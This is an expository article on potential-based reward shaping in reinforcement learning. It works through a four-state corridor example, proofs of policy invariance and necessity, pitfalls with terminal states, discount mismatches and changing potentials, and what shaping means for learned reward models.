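# Potential-based reward shaping and its effect on learned reward models

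## Reward functions, shaping and learned reward models

Reward shaping means adding extra reward to a reinforcement learning task so that an agent learns the task sooner. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts by trial and error, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Rewards that specify a task accurately often arrive only at the end, when the robot has closed the door or the player has won the game, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way. However, an agent that maximises the new total may settle on behaviour that does poorly by the original reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one family of added rewards avoids this problem: differences between the values that some function assigns to successive states.

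Engineers often fit a reward function to recorded behaviour or people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. This creates a related problem, because the behaviour or judgements may already reflect shaping. Some kinds of data would be the same without that shaping, so they determine the reward only up to a shaping term, while other kinds are affected by the shaping, which then becomes part of the fitted reward.

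### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

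A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once per elapsed step:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third move adds 0.81 to the return. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on.

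An optimal policy has a value at least as high as every other policy's in every state. A finite MDP always has one and may have several, but they all share the same value functions, V\* and Q\*. These satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

V\*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV\*(s')],

where r is the reward for the next move and s' the state it leads to. In words, a state is worth what its best action is worth, and an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. An agent that knows V\* and the dynamics can act optimally by looking a single step ahead, because V\* already accounts for everything later.

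### A four-state corridor

A very small MDP is enough to work out most of the numbers in this subject by hand. Its four states, A, B, C and G, lie in a line. G is the goal and is terminal, so the episode ends there. From any other state the agent can move left or right, and the move always succeeds, except that moving left from A leaves the agent at A. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Here, "true reward" means a reward like this one, which defines the task before anything is added to it.

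The optimal values can be computed backwards from the goal. G has value 0 because the episode ends there. From C, moving right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Moving left only delays the one available reward, so V\*(C) = 1. From B, moving right gives no reward and leads to C, so V\*(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V\*(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The action values are computed the same way. For example, moving left from B gives no reward and leads to A, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

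| State | V\* | Q\* of moving right | Q\* of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Because of discounting, moving right is the better action in every state, so the optimal policy is unique. With γ = 1, an agent that wandered before entering G would earn the same return as one that went straight there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets a version of this as an exercise, in which a robot receives 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. The robot's designer leaves out the discount, and it shows no improvement however long it trains.

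### Why sparse rewards are slow, and what shaping adds

Only one of the six possible moves in the corridor gives a nonzero reward. Such rewards are called sparse, and they are common because they are easy to specify correctly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also uses sparse rewards for robot arms, giving one for moving into a goal state and zero for every other transition.

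Learning is slow partly because an agent that knows nothing must reach the goal by chance before it has any evidence that one move is better than another. This hardly matters in our short corridor, where an agent that starts at A and tosses a coin for each move needs 12 moves on average to reach G, compared with a minimum of three. But the average grows with the square of the corridor's length. With 100 states before the goal, it is 10,100 moves, and all but the last give zero reward.

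The other delay begins after the first success. One-step Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated action values. After each move, it updates the entry for that move using the reward received and the current estimate at the next state. If all entries start at zero, the first arrival at G changes only the entry for moving right from C. The entry for moving right from B can change only on a later move from B to C, and the entry at A can change only after B's has. Information about the goal therefore spreads back one state at a time. Many algorithms speed this up, but none can pass back a reward that the agent has never found.

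The benefit of dense rewards varies by task. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) studies a model that predicts rewards from images and trains policies on eight robot manipulation tasks. A bare success signal was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window. Most required dense rewards, either hand-written or built by using the model's predictions for shaping. No method solved the assembly task.

Shaping replaces the reward R with R + F, where F rewards what the designer considers progress. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes F as prior knowledge about what good states look like. It warns, with a standard example, that a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. An added reward of this kind, which can change the set of optimal policies, is a task-changing bonus. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision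 Language Model Guidance* uses hand-designed rewards for comparison, which a robot earns for bringing its gripper to an object and the object to its target. It warns that these rewards, though meant to speed up learning, also risk a sub-optimal policy.

Sutton and Barto conclude from cases like these that the reward should state only what the agent is to achieve, not how. A chess program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces, and hints belong in the initial policy or the initial value estimates. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, are more permissive. In their approach, the designer first writes a reward that expresses the task faithfully, even if it is sparse, and then adds extra knowledge in a form that cannot change the task.

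In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Any choice of potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, under conditions that later sections set out. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens the potential to a topographic map that guides the agent towards higher ground. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a simulated person in a grid world receives reward only on reaching a goal cell. To speed up training, the paper uses a typical potential, minus the number of horizontal and vertical steps left to the goal.

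### Dense is not the same as helpful

A reward is dense if it is non-zero almost everywhere. Almost any potential makes a reward dense, including one with randomly generated values, but people usually use "dense shaping" to mean shaping with an informative potential like the one just described, which rises as the agent nears the goal.

Suppose the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to G, so that A, B, C and G have potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0. The shaping reward for moving from B to C is then 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1, and for moving from B to A it is 0.9 × (−3) − (−2) = −0.7. Now suppose the potentials of A, B and C are instead drawn at random and come out as 2, 0 and −1, with G still at 0. The shaping reward is now −0.9 for moving from B to C and 1.8 for moving from B to A. At A, it is −0.2 for bumping into the wall and −2 for moving right. An agent that considered only its next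 reward would reach the goal from any state under the distance potential, but under the random potential it would move from B to A and stay there. The two shaping rewards are equally dense, since both are non-zero on all six moves, and under both, moving right remains the optimal policy for an agent that maximizes the whole return.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) formally defines a reward as "potentially sparse" if some potential would let a greedy agent, which always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, get a higher return than it would without shaping. The paper applies this definition only to rewards that already count as "structurally dense", so a reward can be both structurally dense and potentially sparse.

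A dense reward can be useless as a guide even if it contains no random numbers. Dai and Walter give an example with two states. Every action gives an average reward of 0.89 in one state and 0.9 in the other, and an attempt to switch states succeeds one time in twenty. The agent should reach the better state and stay there, but in both states trying to switch gives the same average reward as staying. Giving the better state a potential of 0.1 separates the actions. An attempt to switch then gives an average of 0.895 in either state, which is more than staying in the worse state gives and less than staying in the better one.

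Shaping brings only a modest gain in that example, lowering Dai and Walter's measure of task difficulty from 2.2 to 2.1. The measure is the largest reward shortfall an agent must expect when it travels between any two states by the route that minimises this shortfall. Dai and Walter also prove that, in a large class of MDPs, a potential can at most halve or double this measure. The result applies to agents that maximise average reward per step, and to algorithms whose performance guarantees depend on the measure. They expect that shaping might matter more in other settings, such as those with discounted returns. How much an agent gains from a given potential also depends on its initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

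### Rewards learned from data

Everything so far assumes that somebody can write down the true reward, but for many tasks nobody can. Most readers can tell a good summary of an article from a bad one, for example, but it is hard to write a formula that does the same. Engineers can instead fit a function, called a reward model, to demonstrations or judgements and use it as the reward.

Demonstrations are recordings of a person or another agent performing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning uses them to look for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would be sensible. The recordings never fully determine the reward. If a demonstrator in the corridor always moves right, a reward of 1 for entering G explains the behaviour, but so does a reward of 5. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, though only trivially, because all policies are then equally good.

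Comparisons come from judges, who see two trajectory fragments and pick the better one. The fitting procedure then searches for a reward that gives higher totals to the fragments judges prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT, usually works this way, except that judges compare two responses to the same prompt.

Both sources leave some ambiguity, and whether it does harm depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this precise through invariances, which are changes to a reward that do not affect a given kind of data or a given use of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of the intended use the same. A learned reward is mainly used to compute an optimal policy, and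 potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal.

### Two questions about shaping

Reward shaping raises two questions that are easily confused. The first question, about training, is which policy an agent converges to when it learns from a shaped reward. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) considers two MDPs that differ only in their rewards and asks when an optimal policy for the modified one is also optimal for the original. The second question, about inference, is which reward a model converges to when its training data came from a shaped source, such as an agent that learned from a shaped reward or a judge who gives credit for progress.

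Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can still affect what is inferred about the reward. In the corridor, an agent that has learned the optimal policy with the distance potential moves right from every state, as it would have without shaping, so a recording of its walk doesn't reveal the potential. A judge's comparisons can reveal it if the judge goes by the rewards within each fragment. Under the true reward, the single move from A to B and the single move from B to A both earn zero, so the judge has no preference. If the judge's standard includes the distance potential, the totals are 1.2 and −0.7, so the judge prefers the move from A to B.

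## Why potential-based shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged

Let R be the true reward of a task, F an added reward that may depend on the state, the action and the next state, and R' = R + F the reward the agent learns from. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that if F equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, then R and R' have the same optimal policies, whatever the true reward is and however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Designers rely on this result, which is the sufficiency direction of the theorem. The necessity direction is that if no potential produces F, then there are transition probabilities and a true reward for which no policy that is optimal under R' is optimal under R.

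According to *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, Porteus established a result similar to sufficiency in 1975 and called it the transformation method. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved sufficiency again and added the converse.

The potential in the theorem depends only on the state and stays fixed throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also states the classical guarantee for a potential that does not vary over time. The theorem also has conditions on terminal states and discount factors, which the corridor meets because G has potential 0 and the shaping uses the task's own discount factor.

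### Proof by adding up the rewards

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on until it reaches s_T. After discounting, the shaping contributes

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) for arriving there and loses Φ(s₁) for leaving, but it leaves one step later, so discounting turns the loss into γΦ(s₁) as well, and the two amounts cancel. (This is why the shaping formula has a γ in front of Φ(s') but not in front of Φ(s).) The same happens at every state between the first and the last, and the whole sum collapses, or telescopes, to

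γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

What becomes of the last state's potential depends on how the trajectory ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works through the sum for episodes that stop after a finite number of steps. There the term γᵀΦ(s_T) can survive and affect which policy is best, unless the final state has potential zero. On a trajectory that never ends, the term shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note. In either case, once the last term is gone,

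shaped return = true return − Φ(s₀).

Shaping changes the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same amount. It therefore changes the expected return of every policy from that state by that amount, even if the environment is random. Because the policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, a policy that had the highest expected return before shaping still has it afterwards.

Jenner and colleagues compare this with conservative force fields in physics. Carrying a suitcase from the ground floor to the third floor adds the same potential energy by any staircase, because only the starting and final heights matter. By analogy, they call a reward function "conservative" if it gives the same return on all infinite trajectories that start in the same state. Potential-based shaping on its own is conservative. It gives every policy a return of −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer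 one over another.

### The corridor under two potentials

The informative potential for the corridor is again minus the distance to the goal, so A, B, C and G have potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0. From here on, the random potential has newly drawn values of 2, −1 and 3 at A, B and C, and is still 0 at G. The table shows the total reward for each move, including the true reward of 1 for entering G.

| Move | True reward | With informative potential | With random potential |
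|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.2 | −2.9 |
| A to A (into the wall) | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B to C | 0 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.7 | 2.8 |
| C to G | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C to B | 0 | −0.8 | −3.9 |

The random potential looks ruinous. It turns the reward for reaching the goal into a penalty of 2, and it makes the move from A towards the goal cost 2.9 when bumping into the wall costs only 0.2. However, the returns tell a different story. An agent that walks straight from A to G earns

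1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.81

with the informative potential and

−2.9 + 0.9 × 3.7 + 0.81 × (−2) = −1.19

with the random one. Its true return is 0.81, and both results equal 0.81 − Φ(A), since Φ(A) is −3 in one case and 2 in the other.

Under the random potential, walking to G has a return of −1.19, which is still better than the alternatives. An agent that bumps into the wall at A forever has a true return of 0. With the random potential it loses 0.2 on every step, for a discounted total of −0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = −2. With the informative potential it gains 0.3 on every step, for a discounted total of 3. Under both potentials, and with no shaping at all, its return is exactly 0.81 lower than that of the agent that walks to G.

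The size of the potential does not affect this comparison. If a designer multiplied the informative potential by 1,000, the walk to G would earn 3,000.81 and the wall 3,000. The gap would still be 0.81, although such a small difference relative to the returns may make learning harder. With a task-changing bonus, the designer has to keep the bonus small enough not to outweigh the true reward.

### Loops can earn a reward

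People often explain the theorem by saying that an agent gains no shaping reward overall from going round a loop, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), use loops with zero total reward to motivate the shaping formula, but label this as the intuition for the undiscounted case. With γ = 1 and the informative potential, moving from A to B adds 1 to the reward and moving back subtracts 1, so the total over the loop is zero.

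With γ = 0.9, the loop from A to B and back to A earns

1.2 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = 0.57.

By the telescoping sum, a loop of k moves that starts and ends in state s earns (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s) from shaping, which has the opposite sign to Φ(s). With the random potential, the same loop from A loses 0.38. Loops of the same length from the same state earn the same total, whatever their route. Bumping into the wall twice also brings the agent from A to A in two moves, and with the informative potential it also earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. Jenner and colleagues include this condition in their definition for finite trajectories, which compares only trajectories of equal length that share a first and a last state.

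The agent still has no reason to go round the loop. One loop earns it 0.57 but delays the walk to the goal by two steps, which cuts the value of that walk from 3.81 to 0.81 × 3.81 ≈ 3.09. The total is about 3.66, less than the 3.81 it would have earned by leaving at once. The difference of 0.15 equals the loss in true return, which the delay reduces from 0.81 to about 0.66.

If the agent loops forever, the shaping rewards form a shrinking series, 0.57 + 0.81 × 0.57 + 0.81² × 0.57 and so on, which adds up to 0.57 / 0.19 = 3. Walking to the goal also earns 3 from shaping, plus 0.81 from the true reward. So potential-based shaping can reward an agent for looping, but the total shaping reward over the whole future is no more than the agent would get by doing anything else.

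### Proof from the Bellman equation

The telescoping proof compares whole trajectories. Another proof works with action values and also shows what shaping does to them. Klassen sets out its steps. It begins with the Bellman optimality equation of the original task, written for action values:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ maxₐ' Q\*(s', a')].

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s') and take it away again. The amount taken away can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s') is the same for every next action a'. The result is

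Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ' (Q\*(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The first three terms in the square brackets are the shaped reward R'. If Q'(s, a) stands for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q'(s, a) = E[R'(s, a, s') + γ maxₐ' Q'(s', a')].

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q' must be the optimal action-value function of the shaped task. In short,

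Q'(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so shaping changes all the action values in a state by the same amount, and the action with the highest value stays the same. The new values in the corridor are as follows.

| State | Informative: right | Informative: left | Random: right | Random: left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.81 | 3.729 | −1.19 | −1.271 | 0.081 |
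| B | 2.9 | 2.729 | 1.9 | 1.729 | 0.171 |
| C | 2 | 1.81 | −2 | −2.19 | 0.19 |

The last column is the same for both potentials and for the unshaped corridor. It is closely related to the optimal advantage of an action, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which compares the action with the best action in that state. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. In the corridor, moving left has an optimal advantage of −0.081 at A, −0.171 at B and −0.19 at C. Shaping does not change any optimal advantage, because it lowers Q\* and V\* by the same Φ(s). *Reward Shaping* draws the same conclusion. Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, so shaping does not change it either.

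By a similar derivation, shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the value function of any fixed policy π, optimal or not. In the corridor, an agent that tosses a coin for every move has a value of about 0.43 at A, compared with 0.81 for the optimal policy. The two values are 3.43 and 3.81 with the informative potential, and −1.57 and −1.19 with the random potential, so the difference remains 0.38.

Klassen concludes that potential-based shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, which matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. A policy that falls at most 0.01 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls at most 0.01 short in the original task. However, shaping can change the ratio of a policy's value to the optimum. The coin-tosser's value at A is 53% of the optimum without shaping and 90% with the informative potential, so an experimenter who reports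 performance as a percentage of the best possible return should calculate it from the true reward.

### What necessity claims

To see why only potentials give the guarantee, suppose that an added reward F is conservative, so that F by itself adds up to the same total on every infinite trajectory from a given state. We can then define Φ(s) as minus that total. An agent that moves from s to s' collects F(s, a, s') at once and the total from s' one step later, so

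−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s').

Rearranging this gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which has the potential-based form. Therefore, if F is not potential-based, it must add up to different totals on some two trajectories that start in the same state. Jenner and colleagues prove this for bounded rewards and γ below 1.

The rest of the argument constructs a task in which the difference between the two totals, d, changes the optimal policy. The agent picks one of the two routes at the start and has no further choices. The true reward makes the route with the lower F total better by d/2, so before shaping the agent should take that route. Shaping adds an advantage of d to the other route, which makes it better by d/2. After shaping, the agent should therefore take the other route, and no policy that is optimal then was optimal before.

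In the 1999 version, whoever constructs this task may let any action lead from any state to any other, so very short routes are enough, such as going to a resting state directly or through one other state. *Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse because of this assumption. A designer often knows more about the environment, for example that a robot in a grid can only move to a neighbouring cell. Some reward additions that don't come from a potential could conceivably be safe in all grids, even though they are unsafe in environments that allow jumps between any two states.

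Jenner and colleagues rule this out for many such cases. Their proof assumes only that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions can lead to them, a condition they call distinguishing actions. A potential is still the only safe choice for a designer who knows which moves are impossible but is unsure about the rest, such as where the walls are.

These guarantees hold across many tasks. Potential-based shaping is necessary for them, but an added reward that doesn't come from a potential may still do no harm in a particular task. Ng, Harada and Russell write in their abstract that other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP.

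Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 0.1 for moving from A to B and nothing for any other move. We can check whether a potential could produce this bonus by comparing pairs of two-move routes with the same start and end, which Jenner and colleagues call diamonds. A potential would give both routes the same discounted total. Going from B to A and back earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but going from B to C and back earns nothing, so no potential could produce this bonus.

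The bonus nevertheless leaves the optimal policy unchanged in this corridor. At B, moving right is still worth 0.9, and moving left is worth 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.81) = 0.819. Moving right also remains the better action at A and C. Now suppose that entering G earns 0.5 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. Moving right from B is then worth 0.45, while moving left is worth at least 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.405) = 0.4545. The agent does best to turn back at B and collect the bonus repeatedly, so it never reaches the goal. Turning back becomes the better choice when the bonus exceeds 0.19 times the goal reward.

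*Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, states necessity with the same "there exists" and also notes that more changes may be harmless once the transition probabilities and the true reward are fixed.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* describes all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies of a single task unchanged. A new reward keeps the old optimal policies if some function Ψ of the state satisfies two conditions. The expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s') must equal Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before, and it must be less than Ψ(s) for every other action.

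Here Ψ serves as the new optimal value function. For the bonus of 0.1, Ψ meets the condition with values of 0.91, 0.9 and 1 at A, B and C if the goal reward is 1, but no values work if the goal reward is 0.5. The condition is exact, but a designer can apply it only by knowing which actions are optimal, and someone who knew that would have little need for shaping. Potential-based shaping can be used without knowing the optimal actions.

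### Multiplying the reward by a positive number

The one other change that is safe in every task is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number c. This multiplies every return by c, so the order of the policies stays the same. With a goal reward of 5 in the corridor, the optimal values of A, B and C become 4.05, 4.5 and 5, and moving right remains the best action everywhere. A negative c would reverse the order, and c = 0 would make all policies equal. A designer can also combine scaling with shaping, since the reward cR + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has optimal values cV\*(s) − Φ(s) and the same optimal policies as R.

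Unlike shaping, scaling changes the differences between policies. When the goal reward is 5, the agent that stays at the wall falls 4.05 short of the optimum instead of 0.81, and all optimal advantages are five times as large.

*Inverse RL* incorrectly lists scaling as a special case of the shaping theorem. Doubling the corridor's reward adds 1 for entering G and nothing elsewhere. A potential that did this would have to be zero at A, because bumping into the wall adds nothing, and then also zero at B and C. Since the potential is zero at G too, it would add nothing for the move into G.

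This does not contradict necessity, because the amount that scaling adds depends on the true reward. Adding the same 1 to a different true reward can change the optimal policy. Suppose the true reward for entering G is −0.5. The optimal policy is then never to enter G, but with the extra 1 the agent would receive 0.5 for entering.

### The ideal potential

Sufficiency holds for good and bad potentials alike, so it gives no advice about which one to choose. The formula for the shaped values does. Since the optimal value of each state in the shaped task is V\*(s) − Φ(s), a designer who could set Φ = V\* would make all these values zero. The Bellman equation then loses its second term, and

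Q'(s, a) = E[R'(s, a, s')].

An action's value equals its expected immediate reward. The agent no longer has to work out how its choice affects later rewards, because the potential already includes those effects in the immediate reward.

In the corridor, the ideal potential is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B, 1 at C and 0 at G. The shaped reward for moving from A to B is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the moves from B to C and from C to G also earn 0. Moving left earns −0.081 at A, −0.171 at B and −0.19 at C. These rewards equal the optimal advantages given earlier. In general, when Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward for an action is its optimal advantage, so an optimal action earns zero on average and a suboptimal action immediately earns a negative reward whose average size equals its regret.

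Parr illustrates the benefit with value iteration, an algorithm for tasks with known transition probabilities and rewards. It sets every state's value to zero, then repeatedly updates all the values with the Bellman equation. In the unshaped corridor, the first pass finds the value of C, the second that of B and the third that of A. With the ideal potential, the initial zeros are already correct, and a single pass confirms them. An agent that learns from experience must still try each action to find out what it earns. If the environment is random, it must try each action several times, because only the average reward equals the optimal advantage.

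However, the agent is still trying to find V\*, so Klassen uses the result as a guide to choosing a potential that approximates V\*. A rough estimate is often easy to make.

One of the 1999 experiments uses a square grid in which the agent receives −1 per step and future rewards are not discounted, so V\* is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Most attempts to approach the goal should therefore make about 0.8 steps of progress, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A cell eight steps from the goal has a potential of −10. The experiments also use half of this potential, which is still proportional to distance but underestimates the number of steps needed.

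Another task requires the agent to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance alone is a poor estimate of the steps left, because the agent might be next to the goal with every flag still to collect. The state also records which flags the agent has, so the potential can depend on them. The designers count five subgoals, the four flags and the goal, and treat the current one as half done. An agent with no flags therefore has 4.5 subgoals left, and an agent with two flags has 2.5. The potential is minus the fraction of subgoals left, multiplied by an estimate of the number of steps the whole task requires.

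An approximation of V\* can be useful even when its values are far from V\*. In the corridor, the informative potential is −3 at A, where V\* is 0.81. It leaves shaped values of 3.81, 2.9 and 2, whereas the ideal potential would make them all zero. With either potential, an agent that considers only its next reward reaches the goal.

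## The conditions the guarantee depends on

The corridor meets every condition of the theorem, but practical systems often break one of them. When that happens, the shaping rewards no longer add up to −Φ(s₀). If the difference depends on what the agent does, it can change which policy is optimal.

### Terminal states

When an episode ends after T moves, the shaped return includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T), and the agent can often choose the state where the episode ends. Suppose an agent is one step from two exits with rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the designer has given them potentials of 0 and 0.5. The potential of the agent's current state is subtracted from both returns, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leaving it out, with γ = 0.9, the shaped return is 1 for the better exit and 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25 for the worse one, so the agent maximizes its shaped return by taking the worse exit.

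Grześ solves this by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. He had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final move, but the sum then ends at the second-to-last state and leaves γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}), which also depends on the route. With a terminal potential of zero, the final move still subtracts the potential of the state the agent is leaving, which cancels what the agent gained by arriving there.

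If the potential is positive and rises towards the goal, that last subtraction makes the shaping reward for reaching the goal negative. This doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it may make a learner that has only just found the goal less likely to return to it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps its potential below 0.9 in tasks where the goal reward is 1, so that the shaped reward for reaching the goal stays positive.

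Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential is safe only if γ = 1 and every policy eventually ends the episode. With discounting, a shared potential c adds γᵀc to the return of an episode that ends after T steps, so the amount added depends on how soon the episode ends. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a potential of −1.2 at G would add 0.729 × (−1.2) ≈ −0.87 to the three-step walk from A. This outweighs the walk's true return of 0.81, so the agent would do better to stay at the wall forever. A designer therefore cannot freely add a constant to the potential of every state in an episodic task, because the terminal states have to stay at zero.

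Many training set-ups also stop an episode after a fixed number of moves. Grześ shows that the state where the agent happens to be then counts as terminal, and needs potential zero, even if it is an ordinary state in other episodes. Suppose the corridor's episodes start at A and stop after three moves, and the designer uses the random potential (2, −1 and 3 at A, B and C) without this correction. Walking to G earns −1.19, as before. But an agent that first bumps into the wall and then walks to C earns

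−0.2 + 0.9 × (−2.9) + 0.81 × 3.7 ≈ 0.19.

This policy has a true return of 0, but it is now the best one because the episode ends while the agent is in the state with the highest potential. If the potential of C counts as zero when the episode ends there, the same three moves earn −2, and walking to G is again the best choice.

### The discount factor

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states that the γ in the shaping formula must be the discount factor the agent uses in its updates. The two can easily differ if the shaping is part of the environment's code and somebody later tunes the agent's discount factor without updating γ there.

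To see what a mismatch does, let γ₁ be the discount factor in the shaping formula and γ₂ the agent's own. Adding and subtracting γ₂Φ(s') gives

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

The part in square brackets is correct shaping for this agent, so it cannot change the optimal policies. The remaining term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'), is an extra reward for entering s', and it generally doesn't cancel over the rest of the trajectory.

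Suppose the corridor's shaping uses the informative potential and γ₁ = 0.9, but the agent trains with γ₂ = 0.99. The extra reward is then −0.09Φ(s'). Since the potential is −3 at A and rises to 0 at G, the agent receives an extra 0.27 for every move that ends at A, 0.18 at B, 0.09 at C and nothing at G. In other words, it earns more the further it stays from the goal. Bumping into the wall at A gives a total reward of 0.3 each time, so staying there for ever earns

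0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30,

while walking to the goal earns

1.2 + 0.99 × 1.1 + 0.99² × 2 ≈ 4.25.

With correct shaping at γ = 0.99, staying would earn 3 and walking 3.98, so the agent would walk to the goal. A much smaller mismatch still reverses the choice. At γ₂ = 0.93, staying earns about 4.29 and walking about 3.95.

Leaving γ out of the shaping formula is the same mistake with γ₁ = 1. Grześ gives the resulting form, Φ(s') − Φ(s), as an example that loses the guarantee, even though it sums to zero around every loop. If the agent discounts at 0.9, this form adds 0.1Φ(s') to the correct shaping reward. With the informative potential, the extra reward does no harm in the corridor because it is a penalty that grows with distance from the goal.

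The result changes if the potentials are 0, 1 and 2 at A, B and C, and 0 at G, even though they also rise on the way to the goal. Entering G from C earns 1 − 2 = −1. Moving from C to B and back earns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, and repeating this forever earns −0.1 / 0.19 ≈ −0.53. The agent therefore does better by moving back and forth between B and C than by finishing the task.

### Potentials that change during training

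A potential that a program learns during training keeps changing. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee can survive this if each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in the state. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time when the agent reached s and t' the time when it reaches s'. The agent gains γΦ(s', t') on arriving in s'. When it leaves, it loses the same Φ(s', t'), even if an update has changed the potential of s' in the meantime. The sum telescopes as before, and the shaped return equals the true return minus Φ(s₀, t₀).

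A program that looks up both potentials at the time of the move breaks this cancellation. If the agent arrives at B when Φ(B) is −2, and an update raises it to −1 before the agent leaves, the move out of B contributes 1 instead of −(−2) = 2. The agent loses 1 just for being at B during the update. If the potential keeps changing, these errors favour states whose potential is falling.

Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can converge while its potential is still changing, which some researchers had believed impossible. They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received −1 per step and 100 at the goal, with no discounting. Each time it entered a state, the program drew a new potential for that state, either between 0 and 50 or between 0 and the state's distance to the goal. The second range encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions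 of 1,000 episodes, agents with either potential learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

This experiment is a weaker test of changing potentials than it appears. The individual values never settle, but their averages stay the same throughout training. In the first version, the average potential is 25 in every state, and in the second it is half the distance to the goal. A learner that averages over many visits is therefore trained on something close to a fixed potential. If the potential is instead learned alongside the policy, its average can drift as the policy changes.

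### Potentials learned alongside the policy

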